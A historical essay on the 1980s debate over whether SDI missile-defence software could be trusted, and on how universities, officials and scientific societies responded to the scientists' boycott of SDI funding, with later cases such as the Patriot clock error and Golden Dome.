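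The groups would also not be entirely independent. Analysts at the Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that if battle managers could not share tracking data, each would have to follow more objects and might have to tell warheads from decoys by itself, which would make its program more complicated. Sharing only a little data would not help much, because computers need about the same procedures to exchange a small amount of data reliably as a large amount.

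The panel's proposal kept some coordination over wide areas. During the midcourse phase, the system would assign priorities among targets to keep too many warheads from converging on one area and overwhelming its last line of defence. The panel admitted that this software would be hard to test directly and that engineers would have to rely on simulation. It also left open how far designers should allow for attacks on the defence itself, a question it considered outside its expertise. Parnas considered such attacks one of the main reasons failures would not be independent.

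Experience with an existing military network supports both sides. Adams's 1990 thesis, *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates*, describes an exercise on the Pentagon's worldwide command network. The network carried messages satisfactorily in routine use but performed far worse when operators connected more regional centres. Tests with a few centres would have misled the testers about the whole network. The panel could reply that this was why it wanted parts that depended less on one another.

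### McCarthy and the telephone network

John McCarthy's objection came before the panel's report and was more sweeping. In a letter drafted on 31 July 1985, McCarthy (1985) wrote that scientists who called reliable SDI software impossible were "speaking beyond their competence" to help the campaign against the programme. The charge was hardly fair to Parnas, who had spent years working on Navy software, but it was fairer to some others. A draft from that August, *Statement on SDI* (1985), quotes the computer scientist Anthony Ralston, who saw no prospect of anyone writing 10 million "correct lines of code" in the foreseeable future. McCarthy was right that no principle of computer science sets such a limit. But Ralston was talking about perfect programs, which neither Parnas nor the panel thought necessary.

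McCarthy's main example was AT&T's electronic telephone switching program. He wrote that it had 50 million lines and 14,000 interconnections, compared with an estimated 4,500 for SDI, and that it had worked well from the moment AT&T put it into operation. *Computing for SDI* (1985), a set of notes from three days earlier, gives the program's length as about 10 million lines.

People who designed and maintained AT&T's switching systems had a different experience. They wrote in a letter to Congress, quoted by the Office of Technology Assessment, that new equipment "rarely performs reliably" when it first joins the network. New software had about one error per thousand lines, and extensive testing and simulation could not find every error. At that rate, 50 million lines would contain 50,000 errors. Most calls still got through, which supports the Eastport panel's view that a system can be useful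 despite its errors. But telephone engineers could send calls around a failed switching centre while they repaired it.

McCarthy also wanted engineers to simulate battles more demanding than a real attack and to prove parts of the program correct. *Computing for SDI* acknowledges that the programs would have to cope with uncertainty about the enemy's weapons, which is close to Parnas's objection. McCarthy thought first-class researchers had an excellent chance of solving the problem, but Parnas argued that nobody could know before a war whether they had succeeded.

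### The congressional study of 1988

Congress had asked the Office of Technology Assessment to examine whether SDI could meet its software requirements. Parnas and Charles Seitz, a member of the Eastport panel, served on the Office's advisory panel, but the Office alone was responsible for the findings. In May 1988 its analysts reported a "significant probability" that the software would fail catastrophically the first time the United States used the system in a real war. By "significant" they meant large enough to take seriously, and they gave no number. They arbitrarily defined a catastrophic failure as a loss of at least 90% of the expected performance. By that definition, a defence designed to destroy 10,000 warheads would have failed catastrophically if it stopped only 1,000.

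They reached this judgement by asking which features lead people to trust the large software systems that work. They then looked for those features in SDI, in the telephone network and in Safeguard, an American missile defence of the 1970s that was never used in combat.

| Reason to trust a large software system | SDI | Safeguard | Telephone network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and heavy use | No | No | Yes |
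| Predictable conditions | No | No | Yes |
| Failures that do little harm | No | No | Yes |
| A task that changes little | No | Yes | Yes |
| Earlier systems that engineers knew well | No | Yes | Yes |
| Disciplined development | Unknown | Yes | Yes |

Safeguard is the more revealing comparison because it was also a missile defence. Its developers drew on a series of systems going back to anti-aircraft guns in the Second World War, and each system typically differed from the one before in only one or two components. Nobody had comparable experience of attacking missiles in the boost phase.

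SDI's requirements would also keep changing, and the Soviet Union would partly control how fast, because a new countermeasure could force the Americans to revise the software and test it all over again. In complex programs, corrections eventually introduce more errors than they remove. The analysts therefore thought the software might never pass even realistic peacetime tests. SDIO's officials replied that adequate testing would be possible, and that the Minuteman missile and the Navy's Aegis air-defence system had entered service without complete system tests.

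SDIO followed the Eastport panel's advice selectively. By June 1987 it had spent or was about to commit $276 million for battle management. About 28% of this was for battle simulations and better simulators, which the panel had strongly recommended. Only about 1% was for making hardware and software tolerate faults, although the panel had wanted considerable emphasis on that too.

### The Heritage Foundation's reply

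Robert Jarrell, a defence consultant, answered the congressional study in *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* (1989), written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute that supported SDI. He accused critics of attacking a centralised system that SDIO no longer planned to build. His main example was Brilliant Pebbles, a proposal for thousands of small satellites that would each find a missile and crash into it with little central guidance. Private estimates put its software at 700,000 lines, of which each interceptor would need at most 200,000, while some critics had spoken of 100 million lines.

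This took the Eastport design nearly to its limit. It would make the software easier to write and test. But Parnas had said that his argument did not depend on size, and thousands of similar interceptors could share the same error. The estimates of size were also unreliable. Jarrell put Aegis at about 16 million lines of code, and the Office of Technology Assessment put it at about 2 million instructions, though they may have counted different parts of the system.

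Jarrell's better example was Delta 180, a September 1986 SDIO experiment in which a spacecraft tracked a rocket in space and destroyed it by colliding with it. Programmers wrote about a million lines of code for it in six months, and the software worked perfectly the first time. The experiment is good evidence against any claim that large new programs always fail on first use. But it involved one target in a test that SDIO had arranged, so it is little evidence of how a program would perform when an enemy did something unexpected.

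He also argued that simulation was especially suitable for testing software because a program processes simulated data just as it would the same data from a real attack. That is true, but simulation can test the software only against attacks that engineers have thought to simulate.

The Heritage Foundation paper was more persuasive about what it called a double standard. The United States trusted its nuclear missiles although it had never launched them in a full-scale attack, as the congressional analysts had also noticed. An important difference is that a missile flies a tested course towards a target that usually cannot respond, while a defence faces an opponent who has tried to anticipate it. Even so, anyone who demands near certainty from a defence should explain why they accept less from a deterrent.

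### A perfect shield or an uncertain attack

By the late 1980s, the two sides agreed on more of the facts than their language suggested. Few informed people expected error-free software or a full-scale test of the system. The two sides still disagreed about how much confidence simulations and partial tests could provide, but much of the remaining dispute was over what the defence was supposed to achieve.

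Adams traced part of the confusion to different readings of Reagan's speech. Parnas took the goal of making nuclear weapons obsolete to require the end of the American and Soviet arsenals. Cohen thought any progress towards missile defence would be a major accomplishment. In his panel's view, early defences only had to stop enough warheads to make Soviet planners less sure that an attack would succeed, and the panel did not expect them to be "near-perfect". It hoped that by 2000–2010 a better system could deny the planners any reasonable assurance of success.

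Parnas and Herbert Lin, another critic of the software, took up the dispute in letters to the journal *Science* in 1986. Cohen and Seitz replied in *Star Wars Software* (1986) that proposing national policy was not the panel's job and that the word "deterrence" appeared only three times in its report. This was a poor defence, because an engineer cannot judge whether software is good enough without knowing what it has to do, and the panel had chosen a standard when it wrote that early systems need only add to Soviet uncertainty.

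The lower standard makes the software problem less serious. Analysts at the Office of Technology Assessment accepted that a defence might deter an attacker even if its owners doubted it. They thought the risk of a software failure might seem acceptable in a first system with little effect on the strategic balance. But they agreed with Parnas that software the country barely trusted would be a poor basis for overhauling its nuclear strategy.

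Even the modest defence needed the kind of coordination that the Eastport panel wanted to reduce. SDIO planned to save its ground-based interceptors for selected military targets, starting with those that faced the fewest warheads. The congressional analysts considered an attack on 1,000 targets by 2,000 warheads, with one aimed at each of 500 targets and three at each of the others. The defence has 1,000 interceptors that never miss. If it fires them at random warheads, about 312 targets survive. If its computers first work out where every warhead is going, 666 survive. Coordination more than doubles the number saved, a far larger benefit than the panel had found in the boost phase. But it requires the computers to distinguish warheads from decoys and predict where the warheads will land, so a new decoy or a manoeuvring warhead could defeat the plan.

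### What later missile defences revealed

No one has used a missile defence against a full-scale nuclear attack, so Parnas's prediction remains untested. Smaller battles have provided some evidence.

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile struck a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. A nearby Patriot missile-defence battery had failed to track it. In 1992 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, traced the failure to the battery's clock. The computer counted time in tenths of a second and multiplied the count by one-tenth, which has no exact binary form. Because the computer stored only 24 binary digits, each tick introduced an error of about a ten-millionth of a second. After 100 hours of operation, the error had grown to about a third of a second. A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that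 time, so the radar searched for it in the wrong place.

The Patriot's designers had expected it to defend against aircraft and to run for only a few hours at a time. In Saudi Arabia it ran for days and faced much faster targets, and this unforeseen use made the arithmetic error dangerous. Israeli users had reported the loss of accuracy two weeks before the attack, and the Army had written a correction, but it did not reach Dhahran until the day after. One error in one battery does not prove that a larger defence would fail, but users found it and programmers corrected it by the ordinary process that Parnas said a nuclear attack would not allow.

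Patriot software had other problems in the Iraq war of 2003. *Who Speaks for Science?*, Kanakia's account of a talk by the historian Rebecca Slayton, attributes two friendly-fire incidents to bugs. That may be too simple. The British inquiry into one of them, the loss of a Tornado aircraft, found that the Patriot's criteria for recognising anti-radar missiles were very broad. It also found problems with crew training and with the identification of friendly aircraft. The criteria did not describe the enemy precisely enough, so software that followed them correctly could still shoot down the wrong aircraft. Better coding alone would not have prevented the loss.

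Israel's Iron Dome is the best evidence for those who argued that the software could be trusted. It has shot down thousands of short-range rockets since 2011, which shows that missile-defence software can be reliable. But its engineers have had many real attacks to learn from and time between attacks to improve the system.

### What proofs can and cannot settle

Later work has weakened Parnas's doubts about proving programs correct more than any other part of his argument. The proofs he knew of covered programs of fewer than 500 lines. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia published a machine-checked proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, with about 8,700 lines of code. AI systems now write machine-checked proofs too, which could greatly reduce the effort involved. A battle-management program of several million lines would still be far larger than seL4, but length is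 a weaker objection than it was.

Klein's team could specify how seL4 should behave because its designers were free to decide that, whereas designers of a missile defence cannot decide how enemy decoys will behave. Proof would have had limits even for the Patriot's clock. The designers expected the battery to run for a few hours. They could have proved the clock accurate enough for that, and the battery would still have failed after 100 hours.

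Engineers can also simulate many more battles than they could in 1985, and they could use AI to search for countermeasures they had overlooked. This would prepare a defence for more kinds of attack. But they still cannot check the simulations against a real large attack, and an opponent can use AI to look for weaknesses too. Parnas's argument is therefore strongest where it depends on the enemy's behaviour and the lack of a realistic rehearsal, rather than on the limits of programming skill.

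### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a new missile defence for the United States, which his administration later named Golden Dome. His order called for interceptors in space that could hit missiles in the boost phase. It also extended the defence to hypersonic and cruise missiles, which can manoeuvre and so do not follow the predictable paths of ordinary warheads coasting through space. In May Trump said the system would cost about $175 billion, would be working within three years and would have a success rate "very close to 100 percent".

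That promise is much closer to Reagan's shield than to the partial defence that SDIO planned to build first. Parnas's objection applies to it almost unchanged, because nobody could establish such a success rate against a large nuclear attack before one took place. But Trump's order also committed the United States to keeping a secure second-strike force, meaning enough nuclear weapons to retaliate after an attack. A government with such a force does not have to trust the software completely, though it does have to consider how Russia and China will respond to a defence that might work.

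## How universities, officials and other scientists responded, 1985 to 1988

Some professors wanted SDI money, while others wanted everyone to refuse it. Cornell, Michigan and MIT all left the choice to individual researchers, though Michigan's governing board made its preference clear. Some critics thought that even a voluntary boycott put unfair pressure on colleagues. A senior Pentagon official said he did not want to give money to outspoken opponents of the Defense Department's aims.

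### Why universities did not ban SDI research

Unlike an individual refusal, an institutional ban takes the choice away from colleagues who disagree. At Cornell, the research vice-president, Joseph Ballantyne, thought that SDI's opponents had dropped the idea of a ban because of the administrative burden and the precedent it would set. Both worries were reasonable. It would have been difficult to decide what counted as SDI research, because IST was paying for work on crystals and the Office of Naval Research was handling some of the contracts. A university that had once forbidden research for political reasons would also have found it harder to protect unpopular research later, including research by SDI's critics.

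Giving up the ban may also have reduced opposition to the boycott. Ballantyne told Physics Today that a counter-petition was unlikely, partly because he saw no real threat to scientists who wanted to work on SDI.

On 20 September 1985, the University of Michigan's board of regents passed a resolution defending the decisions of individual scholars "to participate or not participate in specific research programs". The regents encouraged those who wanted to do SDI research to go ahead within the university's rules, but offered no similar encouragement to those who refused. Gordon Kane, a Michigan physicist who opposed SDI, thought this was an unusually political statement for regents to make. The pledge's organisers feared that SDIO would cite this kind of institutional support in Congress.

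Michigan already had a rule that could exclude some SDI projects. Guidelines adopted after protests against military research barred the university from signing agreements that kept results from open publication for more than about a year. In 1985 a university committee used this rule to reject a proposal by Raymond Tanter, a political scientist who had worked on arms control for the Reagan administration. He wanted to study the political implications of space-based defences using classified documents, which would have let the government restrict what he published. The regents responded by calling for a review of the guidelines. Such a rule is easier to defend than a political ban because it applies to every sponsor. But it addresses only the pledge's objection about secrecy, and still lets SDIO associate itself with famous names by funding open research.

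MIT's president, Paul Gray, let professors take SDI money but said publicly, including in Physics Today, that nobody should interpret their research as an endorsement by MIT. "This university will not be so used," he said. A letter in the student newspaper had accused MIT officials of trying to stop professors from naming their employer when they criticised SDI in public. The provost, Francis Low, denied this and cited the university's tradition of academic freedom.

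Vera Kistiakowsky, the MIT physicist who had circulated the pledge in her department, doubted that the separation could be maintained. In a talk that the Forum on Physics and Society (1986) published in its newsletter, she pointed out that administrators had to sign each grant, provide space and services for the work, and accept payment for them. IST also meant to give individual grants only for short introductory periods, after which researchers would have to join a larger consortium or programme. A university is involved in the research it houses, as she said, but it does not necessarily support every sponsor's aims, since the same administrators may sign grants for missile defence and for arms control. She and David Mermin at Cornell both expected SDIO to claim the universities' support in Congress regardless.

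### Pressure on colleagues

Jack Ruina, an MIT electrical engineer and former director of DARPA, shared many signers' worries about SDI but objected to their campaign. He accepted that most of them were asking only their colleagues to take a political position, whereas protesters in the 1960s might have asked universities to take one. But he thought asking colleagues did harm too. Academics constantly judge one another's work, and the system depends on their judging it by its merit. If they also judge which causes are just, a researcher may drop a good project because colleagues dislike its sponsor. Ruina considered even informal pressure of this kind "inimical to the fragile academic enterprise".

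Junior researchers had the most reason to worry about taking SDI money. An assistant professor who wanted a grant might need senior colleagues' votes to get tenure, and in dozens of physics departments most of the faculty had signed the pledge. No one seems to have documented a case of signers punishing a colleague for taking the money, but a young researcher who decided not to apply would have left no evidence.

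Philip Siekevitz, a cell biologist at Rockefeller University, replied that Ruina had overlooked the political pressure behind the funding. In *SDI Threatens More Than Academic Freedom*, he argued that research money comes from political decisions by the administration and Congress, and that scientists may resist those decisions and tell other scientists that they are doing so. He wrote that scientists had "no obligation to accept political money". He agreed that organised resistance was bad for academic life, but thought the danger of an uncontrolled arms race, which might destroy the universities along with everything else, was much more important.

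His first argument explains why a scientist may refuse, but it does not show that pressing others to refuse is harmless. It also applies very broadly, because political decisions determine the National Science Foundation's budget too. His second argument works only if SDI increased the danger of war and the boycott reduced it, and Ruina could reasonably have doubted that the boycott had that effect.

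A better reply to Ruina would distinguish persuading colleagues from punishing them. Giving a colleague reasons to turn down a grant is ordinary academic discussion, and a university that discouraged it would have less academic freedom. The harm begins when the colleague's answer affects a promotion or the review of a proposal. The pledge asked signers only to encourage others, and Kistiakowsky stopped approaching colleagues at MIT who had already declined. Still, the organisers publicised how many people had signed in each department, and in a small department everyone may know who did not sign.

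Some of the pressure came from people who wanted the money. Kane had the impression that engineers at Michigan who wanted to criticise SDI expected to be punished for it. His account is second-hand, but a participant in a dispute over Navy funding at MIT gave a more detailed one. According to this participant, the biology faculty voted against asking the Navy to support a new teaching programme. At a second meeting, the department's chairman warned that the administration would not look favourably on a refusal and that the next year's budget would suffer. The faculty then voted to apply. Administrators could apply pressure more directly than petitioners could because they controlled a budget.

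Other critics thought the signers were interfering with democracy. On the same day that the Harvard Crimson's editors praised Harvard's physicists for refusing SDI work, the paper printed a dissent by Nolan, *A Disquieting Refusal*. Nolan reminded the physicists that they were "scientists and not policymakers". He thought that free government would become ineffective if every technical elite refused to cooperate with elected leaders. He also found it ironic that members of a profession that had put a man on the moon called a missile defence impossible.

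The moon landing is a poor comparison because a missile defence has to work against an opponent who is trying to defeat it. Nolan's argument about democracy is more serious, but it would apply better to people whose refusal could stop a policy that voters had chosen, and professors did not have that power. The government had offered them grants that they were free to decline, and plenty of other researchers had inquired about the money. Even John Kogut, who hoped that the pledge would slow the programme down, wanted to leave the decision to Congress.

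### Donald Hicks and the Pentagon's critics

SDI's supporters sometimes questioned the loyalty of its opponents. In September 1985 the physicist Edward Teller, one of the programme's best-known advocates, said that "many of our own scientists" were spreading misinformation that helped a Soviet propaganda attack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bitter Debate*. Teller did not control any grants, but Donald Hicks, the Pentagon's under-secretary for research and engineering, did. Hicks was a physicist who had spent 24 years at the aircraft manufacturer Northrop.

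When asked about campus critics of defence programmes at his Senate confirmation hearing on 25 July 1985, Hicks said he was "not particularly interested" in sending Defense Department money to places where someone spoke out against the department's aims, "even for basic research". Physics Today's *Pentagon's R&D chief blasts science critics of DOD policies* reported that nobody had mentioned SDI during the exchange, but many people took his answer as a warning that only SDI's supporters should apply for grants.

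Hicks went further in an interview that *Science* published in April 1986. He confirmed his view that the department's money should go only to people who agreed with its policies. He was mainly upset with computer scientists who depended on the Pentagon and doubted that anyone could develop SDI's software, and he called such criticism disloyal. "They're free to keep their mouths shut," he said, adding that he was free not to give them money.

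He also said there was no regulation to this effect, and he would not necessarily cut off universities that employed critics. He would probably not block a critic's grant, he said, if someone persuaded him that the work was vital. These concessions would have protected prominent researchers better than ordinary ones, whose work the department could more easily do without.

Sidney Drell, president of the American Physical Society, found a loyalty test for basic research "chilling", especially because the Defense Department controlled about three-quarters of federal research and development. That figure overstates the department's hold over universities because it includes companies' weapons development. But the department supplied about half of federal funding for university computer science, so the computer scientists Hicks had singled out had good reason to take him seriously.

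Senator William Proxmire called for Hicks to resign, and a White House official described him as "a loose cannon". Hicks then wrote to *Science* that the department did not apply political "litmus tests" and wanted an environment that encouraged controversy. He repeated that he personally was not enthusiastic about paying outspoken critics of national defence policy. Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defense, defended Hicks's right to hold that view and said that grant holders who criticised the department raised "significant ethical considerations". By July Hicks was planning to leave, but the criticism may have had little influence on his decision. He had been fighting with another senior official over their responsibilities, and Weinberger had refused him a new post he wanted.

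There is no sign that Hicks's opinion became policy, and David Parnas kept his Navy contracts after criticising SDI. But such a threat can silence people even without a policy. Agencies reject many good proposals, so a critic whose application failed could not easily tell whether politics was a reason.

Hicks had a point that a funder may prefer people who want its projects to succeed, since an engineer who thinks a weapon is worthless may not be the best person to build it. But his standard was much broader and also applied to a computer scientist who did excellent work for the Navy while saying that SDI's software would be untrustworthy. If the Pentagon had followed it consistently, officials would have heard less from the experts most likely to find faults in their plans. Hicks also unintentionally gave some support to the pledge's argument about legitimacy. If officials expected the researchers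 they funded to share their aims, members of Congress had more reason to read a list of grant recipients as a list of supporters.

### SDI's scientific supporters

The American Physical Society met in Washington on 30 April 1986, a few days after *Science* published the interview with Hicks. Physics Today reported that SDIO's officials were mostly absent. Simon Worden, an assistant to SDIO's director, gave a talk in the morning but arrived late and left early. SDIO sent nobody to two press conferences on SDI that afternoon. In the evening, 300 to 400 people came to a session on how the programme affected physics. One of the two SDIO speakers had cancelled that morning, and the other, IST's director James Ionson, did not appear. The organisers waited 15 or 20 minutes and then started with Kistiakowsky's criticisms.

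The officials gave different explanations for their absence. Ionson said he had decided by himself not to come, for professional and personal reasons, and that his office had cancelled his talk, although the Society had no record of the cancellation. Worden said the officials had decided among themselves because the session "looked like an occasion to beat up on SDI". He denied reports that anyone had ordered them to stay away. Ionson added that public relations for SDIO was not his job, which is hard to reconcile with his earlier remarks to university researchers about how their participation would influence Congress.

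A new group of scientists, the Science and Engineering Committee for a Secure World, was more willing to defend SDI in public. By June 1986 it had about 90 members, roughly half of them physicists. Its acting chairman was Frederick Seitz, a physicist at Rockefeller University (not Charles Seitz, the Caltech computer scientist on SDIO's software panel). The members included the theoretical physicist John Wheeler; Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory; and Hans Mark, chancellor of the University of Texas.

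Their spokesman, Martin Hoffert, read a statement to a Senate subcommittee on 9 May. The members considered it "unscientific and unwise to hastily oppose" a promising programme so early in its research. They also thought that defending people from nuclear attack made moral sense. Judging by the support for laboratory research in the Union of Concerned Scientists' poll, most physicists believed something close to the first argument. It was a good reason not to stop the research, but it did not give any particular scientist a reason to take SDIO's money, or Congress a reason to give the programme billions of dollars.

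The committee overestimated its support. Its members were confident that thousands of scientists and engineers agreed with them, which was probably true in so large a profession. But by October, according to The Christian Science Monitor, a spokesman was claiming that the vast majority of scientists were "either pro or neutral". This was wrong among physicists, as the same poll had found. The committee had about 100 members by then, while the pledge had thousands of signers, though this comparison exaggerates the difference in support because a committee of prominent people recruits differently from a petition. Kogut suggested that the committee was also small because few physicists would publicly defend the general idea of a space-based defence, even if they were interested in working on SDI projects.

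### Who took the money

J. R. Shealy, the Cornell engineer whose crystal research Charles described, was among those who accepted SDI money without arguing for missile defence. The head of electrical engineering at Cornell estimated that up to a quarter of the faculty had some interest in SDI contracts, but he almost certainly meant the faculty of his own department, not the whole university. Being interested also did not mean that they had accepted a contract.

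IST had money, so researchers who wanted to keep their laboratories open had a financial reason to apply, whatever they thought of its purpose. By one count, federal spending on military and civilian research and development was a little over $17 billion each in 1980. By 1987, military spending had risen to $31.4 billion and civilian spending had fallen to $14.3 billion. Kistiakowsky estimated that support for basic research outside SDI fell by about 8% between fiscal years 1985 and 1986.

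In autumn 1985 the University of Texas had nearly $26 million in SDI contracts, more than any other university, while Stanford had just over $4 million. The University of Alabama in Huntsville led a consortium with eight other universities and 13 large defence contractors to work on superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance. It expected about $5 million a year, almost half from SDI.

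SDIO also paid for work at national laboratories that did not design weapons. Brookhaven received a $4 million project to study the effects of radiation and an $11.5 million facility for testing particle beams. Peter Gollon, a physicist who discussed Brookhaven at the Washington meeting, feared that military restrictions would compromise such laboratories' independence. Alex DeVolpi was less worried about Argonne, where funding had increased for both SDI and research on verifying arms control treaties. He thought the two could coexist if the staff kept their professional duties separate from their public responsibilities. But he noted that support for energy and environmental research there was declining.

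Kistiakowsky thought the effects on students would last longest. Students tend to choose thesis subjects that have funding, so one who trained on an SDI project might later have to choose between weapons work and a field that didn't use that training. A temporary programme could therefore change the skills of the next generation of scientists.

Recipients took SDI money for different reasons, so their numbers do not show how many scientists believed in SDI. Some wanted equipment for research they would have done anyway. Others thought the defence would fail but the money would pay for good science, an attitude Parnas had condemned. SDIO could still count all of them as participants.

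### The mathematicians' ballot

Scientific societies also had to decide whether to speak for their members. In a letter in *APS and SDI* (Physics Today, 1986), the Cornell physicist Jay Orear asked the American Physical Society to warn the public that a perfect shield was impossible and that anyone who promised one was engaged in a "scientific hoax". The Society's council considered his proposal in January 1986 and voted to have a committee study whether a statement was desirable.

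In early 1986 a group that included current and former officers began to organise within the American Mathematical Society against the growth of military funding. According to Peace Magazine's *Mathematicians Challenge Military Funding*, they drafted one resolution against involvement in SDI and another in favour of a larger share of civilian funding, but did not ask for an end to military funding. The group included William Thurston, Michael Shub and Barbara Simons, a computer scientist at IBM.

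The Society's leaders disagreed about how to respond. In November 1986 its science policy committee proposed a compromise in which the Society would not discourage any member from taking part in federally funded research, but would "neither encourage nor actively facilitate" work on SDI. Three members of the executive committee voted in favour, one short of the four needed. The American Mathematical Society's *January 1987 Council Minutes* (1987) record that the council voted 17 to 12 to send the motion back for revision. At the same meeting, the council accepted the National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the government, as a corporate member, so the Society was clearly not cutting its ties with military and intelligence agencies.

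The American Mathematical Society put five motions to a vote of its 20,000 members in January 1988. Shulman, in *Math Society to Vote on Military Funds*, noted that the motion on SDI would stop people from seeking SDI funds on the Society's behalf or acting as go-betweens for SDIO and mathematicians who wanted grants, but would not stop individuals from accepting the programme's money. The Society's *Minutes of the Council* (1991) for March give the full results.

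| Motion | For | Against | Abstained | Share of ballots in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Society will lend no support to SDI | 4,034 | 2,293 | 719 | 57% |
| The Society's representatives should try to increase the non-military share of funding | 5,193 | 1,317 | 539 | 74% |
| Agencies should support more individual researchers and not let large projects weaken the field | 6,278 | 298 | 469 | 89% |
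| Agencies should fund a balanced proportion of basic research | 6,355 | 304 | 385 | 90% |
| Agencies should invite proposals openly and have varied experts review them | 6,192 | 257 | 590 | 88% |

The SDI motion received 57% of the vote counting abstentions, and 64% without them. About 35% of members took part, nearly twice the usual turnout for electing the Society's officers, so roughly a fifth of all members voted for the motion. The result is still better evidence of opinion than the pledge's signatures, because opponents could vote too. But the motion combined the claim that many scientists considered SDI unworkable and destabilising with the legitimacy argument, so it is less clear whether its supporters accepted both.

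The motion on civilian funding was much more popular. Shulman reported that it passed by two to one, but the Society's count was almost four to one. Many mathematicians evidently wanted to depend less on the Pentagon but did not want their society to take a position on one weapons programme.

In 1991 the council of the American Mathematical Society asked what the votes had achieved. Its *Minutes of the Council* (1991) for August record two replies. William Jaco, the executive director, reported that nobody representing the Society had helped SDI since the vote. William Browder, a former president, said that the SDI motion had called for inaction and that the Society had accordingly taken no action.

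The second motion caused more trouble, although it was milder and more members had voted for it. It criticised a source of funding that many mathematicians relied on, whereas SDI had given them little money. Browder reported that some Pentagon officials who managed mathematics grants felt that the members had rejected their work, and that relations with them became noticeably colder. A substantial number of members resigned in protest, most of whom also belonged to a society for applied mathematics. Officials at the National Science Foundation were baffled that mathematicians seemed to expect the foundation alone to pay for their field's growth.

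## What the boycott changed, 1986 to 1993

The boycott gave SDI's opponents in Congress something to cite and probably weakened the programme's claim to have scientists' support, but it did not leave SDI short of researchers. No one has traced a particular budget cut to the boycott, and Congress had several other reasons to limit the programme's funding.

### Enough willing researchers

Gronlund and Wright had argued in their first petition that SDI depended crucially on individual scientists. If so, thousands of refusals should have left SDIO with grants it could not place.

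There is no sign that this happened. IST received about 3,000 inquiries in 1985 and had awarded 94 research contracts worth $19.3 million by February 1986, according to the General Accounting Office fact sheet *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1986). That is about 32 inquiries per contract. These were inquiries rather than applications, and they came before the pledge had spread, but IST could have lost nine-tenths of them and still had about three inquiries for every contract. SDIO as a whole had no trouble finding uses for its money either. By December 1985, it and the agencies working for it had committed 96% of the fiscal 1985 budget.

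Physics Today reported in June 1986 that a growing proportion of physics research was funded by SDIO or, more broadly, the Pentagon, even as more physicists signed the boycott pledge. The magazine gave no figures, and other military programmes may have accounted for much of the growth.

So many refusals could have so little effect if the programme needed only a small share of the field. In an invented example, a field has 1,000 researchers and a programme needs 50 of them. If 60% refuse, roughly the share of faculty who signed in the 20 leading physics departments, 400 are still willing, or eight for each post. Some posts would stay empty only if more than 95% of the field refused.

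The example assumes that any willing researcher can do the work. If only 20 people know how to build a certain laser and the programme needs ten of them, 11 refusals cause a shortage. Refusals can also lower the quality of the people hired. Without a boycott, the programme could in principle hire the best 50 of the 1,000. If 60% refuse at every level of ability, it has to go down to about the 125th-best researcher to fill its 50 posts.

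The boycott may well have had this effect on quality, since 19 American Nobel laureates in physics and chemistry signed. Ionson had said his orders were to get the country's "most brilliant minds" involved, but he later said that "two second-rate scientists are as good as one first-rate one". The science writer Steve Nadis, who assessed the boycott in an early 1988 article, interpreted the later remark as a retreat after the best scientists had refused. That is plausible, but nobody seems to have compared the work IST paid for with what the signers might have done. When Nadis asked an SDIO spokesman whether the office was relying on less capable people, the spokesman called the question hypothetical and insisted there had been "absolutely no impact".

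Worden had pointed out that few engineers had signed and that little SDI research was basic. The contract figures support his second point. In fiscal 1985, universities held only 1.9% of the contract money that GAO could classify, while companies held 83%. The university figure is probably too low, since SDIO's records then included only six of IST's 94 contracts. But even if all the missing IST money went to universities, their share would still be only about 3.6%.

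IST's budget was $28 million in fiscal 1985, or 2% of SDIO's appropriation, and $111 million in 1986, or 4%. The 1986 figure includes $20 million reserved by law for small companies, which is why other counts put IST's budget at $91 million. Another $15 million was for research on medical lasers, which left only $76 million for new ideas in missile defence. Even if every professor in the country had joined the boycott, nearly all of SDIO's contractors would have kept working, so the claim that the pledge delayed SDI's research is unsupported.

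### What Congress and SDIO made of the pledge

Most signers relied on the legitimacy argument, which required only that Congress and the public notice who had refused. Members of Congress did notice, and one had the pledge read into the *Congressional Record*. The organisers also regularly briefed senators and representatives. Senator J. Bennett Johnston of Louisiana said he knew of no recent programme that had caused "such a massive outpouring of concern" among scientists and engineers. Representative George Brown of California called it the third great uprising of American scientists against a weapons policy, after the campaigns against atmospheric nuclear tests and the missile defences of the 1960s.

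These remarks show that politicians used the pledge, but not that it changed a vote. Johnston was already a prominent critic of SDI, and politicians readily quote experts who agree with them. An aide who worked on SDI told Nadis that support for it in Congress had become "very thin", but could not say how much of that was due to the boycott. Another aide thought that scientists' statements had mattered in combination. Some scientists refused to work on SDI, others worked on it but were worried, and together they gave Congress the sense that officials had oversold the programme.

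The worried insiders may have been as useful to critics as the refusers. In March 1987, Johnston and Senator William Proxmire published a report based on interviews with more than 60 scientists doing SDI research. It concluded that a defence built in the near future would stop at most 16% of Soviet warheads. Scientists who had refused to take part in the programme could not have supplied this kind of evidence.

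In May 1986, the pledge's organisers announced 6,500 signatures. The same month, 49 senators, nine of them Republicans, signed a letter about SDI. They objected that officials were rushing towards a premature decision and that the budget had "outpaced the progress in technology", as Physics Today reported in January 1987. Their position was closer to the laboratory scientists' request for a smaller research programme than to the pledge. The pledge may have made it easier for cautious senators to sign, but the timing alone is weak evidence of that.

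The best evidence that the pledge hurt SDI's reputation comes from SDIO's director, General James Abrahamson. In autumn 1985 he said that only "a few diehards" still opposed the programme. A year later he admitted that he was disappointed and "losing a little bit", that the opponents' signature drive was "having a lot of impact", and that he would very much have liked many of the signers on his side. He had no obvious reason to exaggerate his difficulties, so his admission deserves more weight than the spokesman's later denial. It shows that the pledge deprived SDIO of support it wanted, although he did not say that Congress had given him less money because of it.

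The wider public seems to have paid less attention. By October 1985 newspapers as far apart as *The Harvard Crimson* and New Zealand's *The Press* had covered the pledge, and *The Wall Street Journal* later argued that taxpayers should not have to subsidise the signers' virtue. But when Gronlund spoke to almost 300 peace activists in Texas, fewer than half had heard of the boycott. The share of Americans who thought a missile defence could work fell from 62% in January 1985, before the boycott began, to 58% in November. That drop could easily be chance, so it is not good evidence that the boycott changed public opinion.

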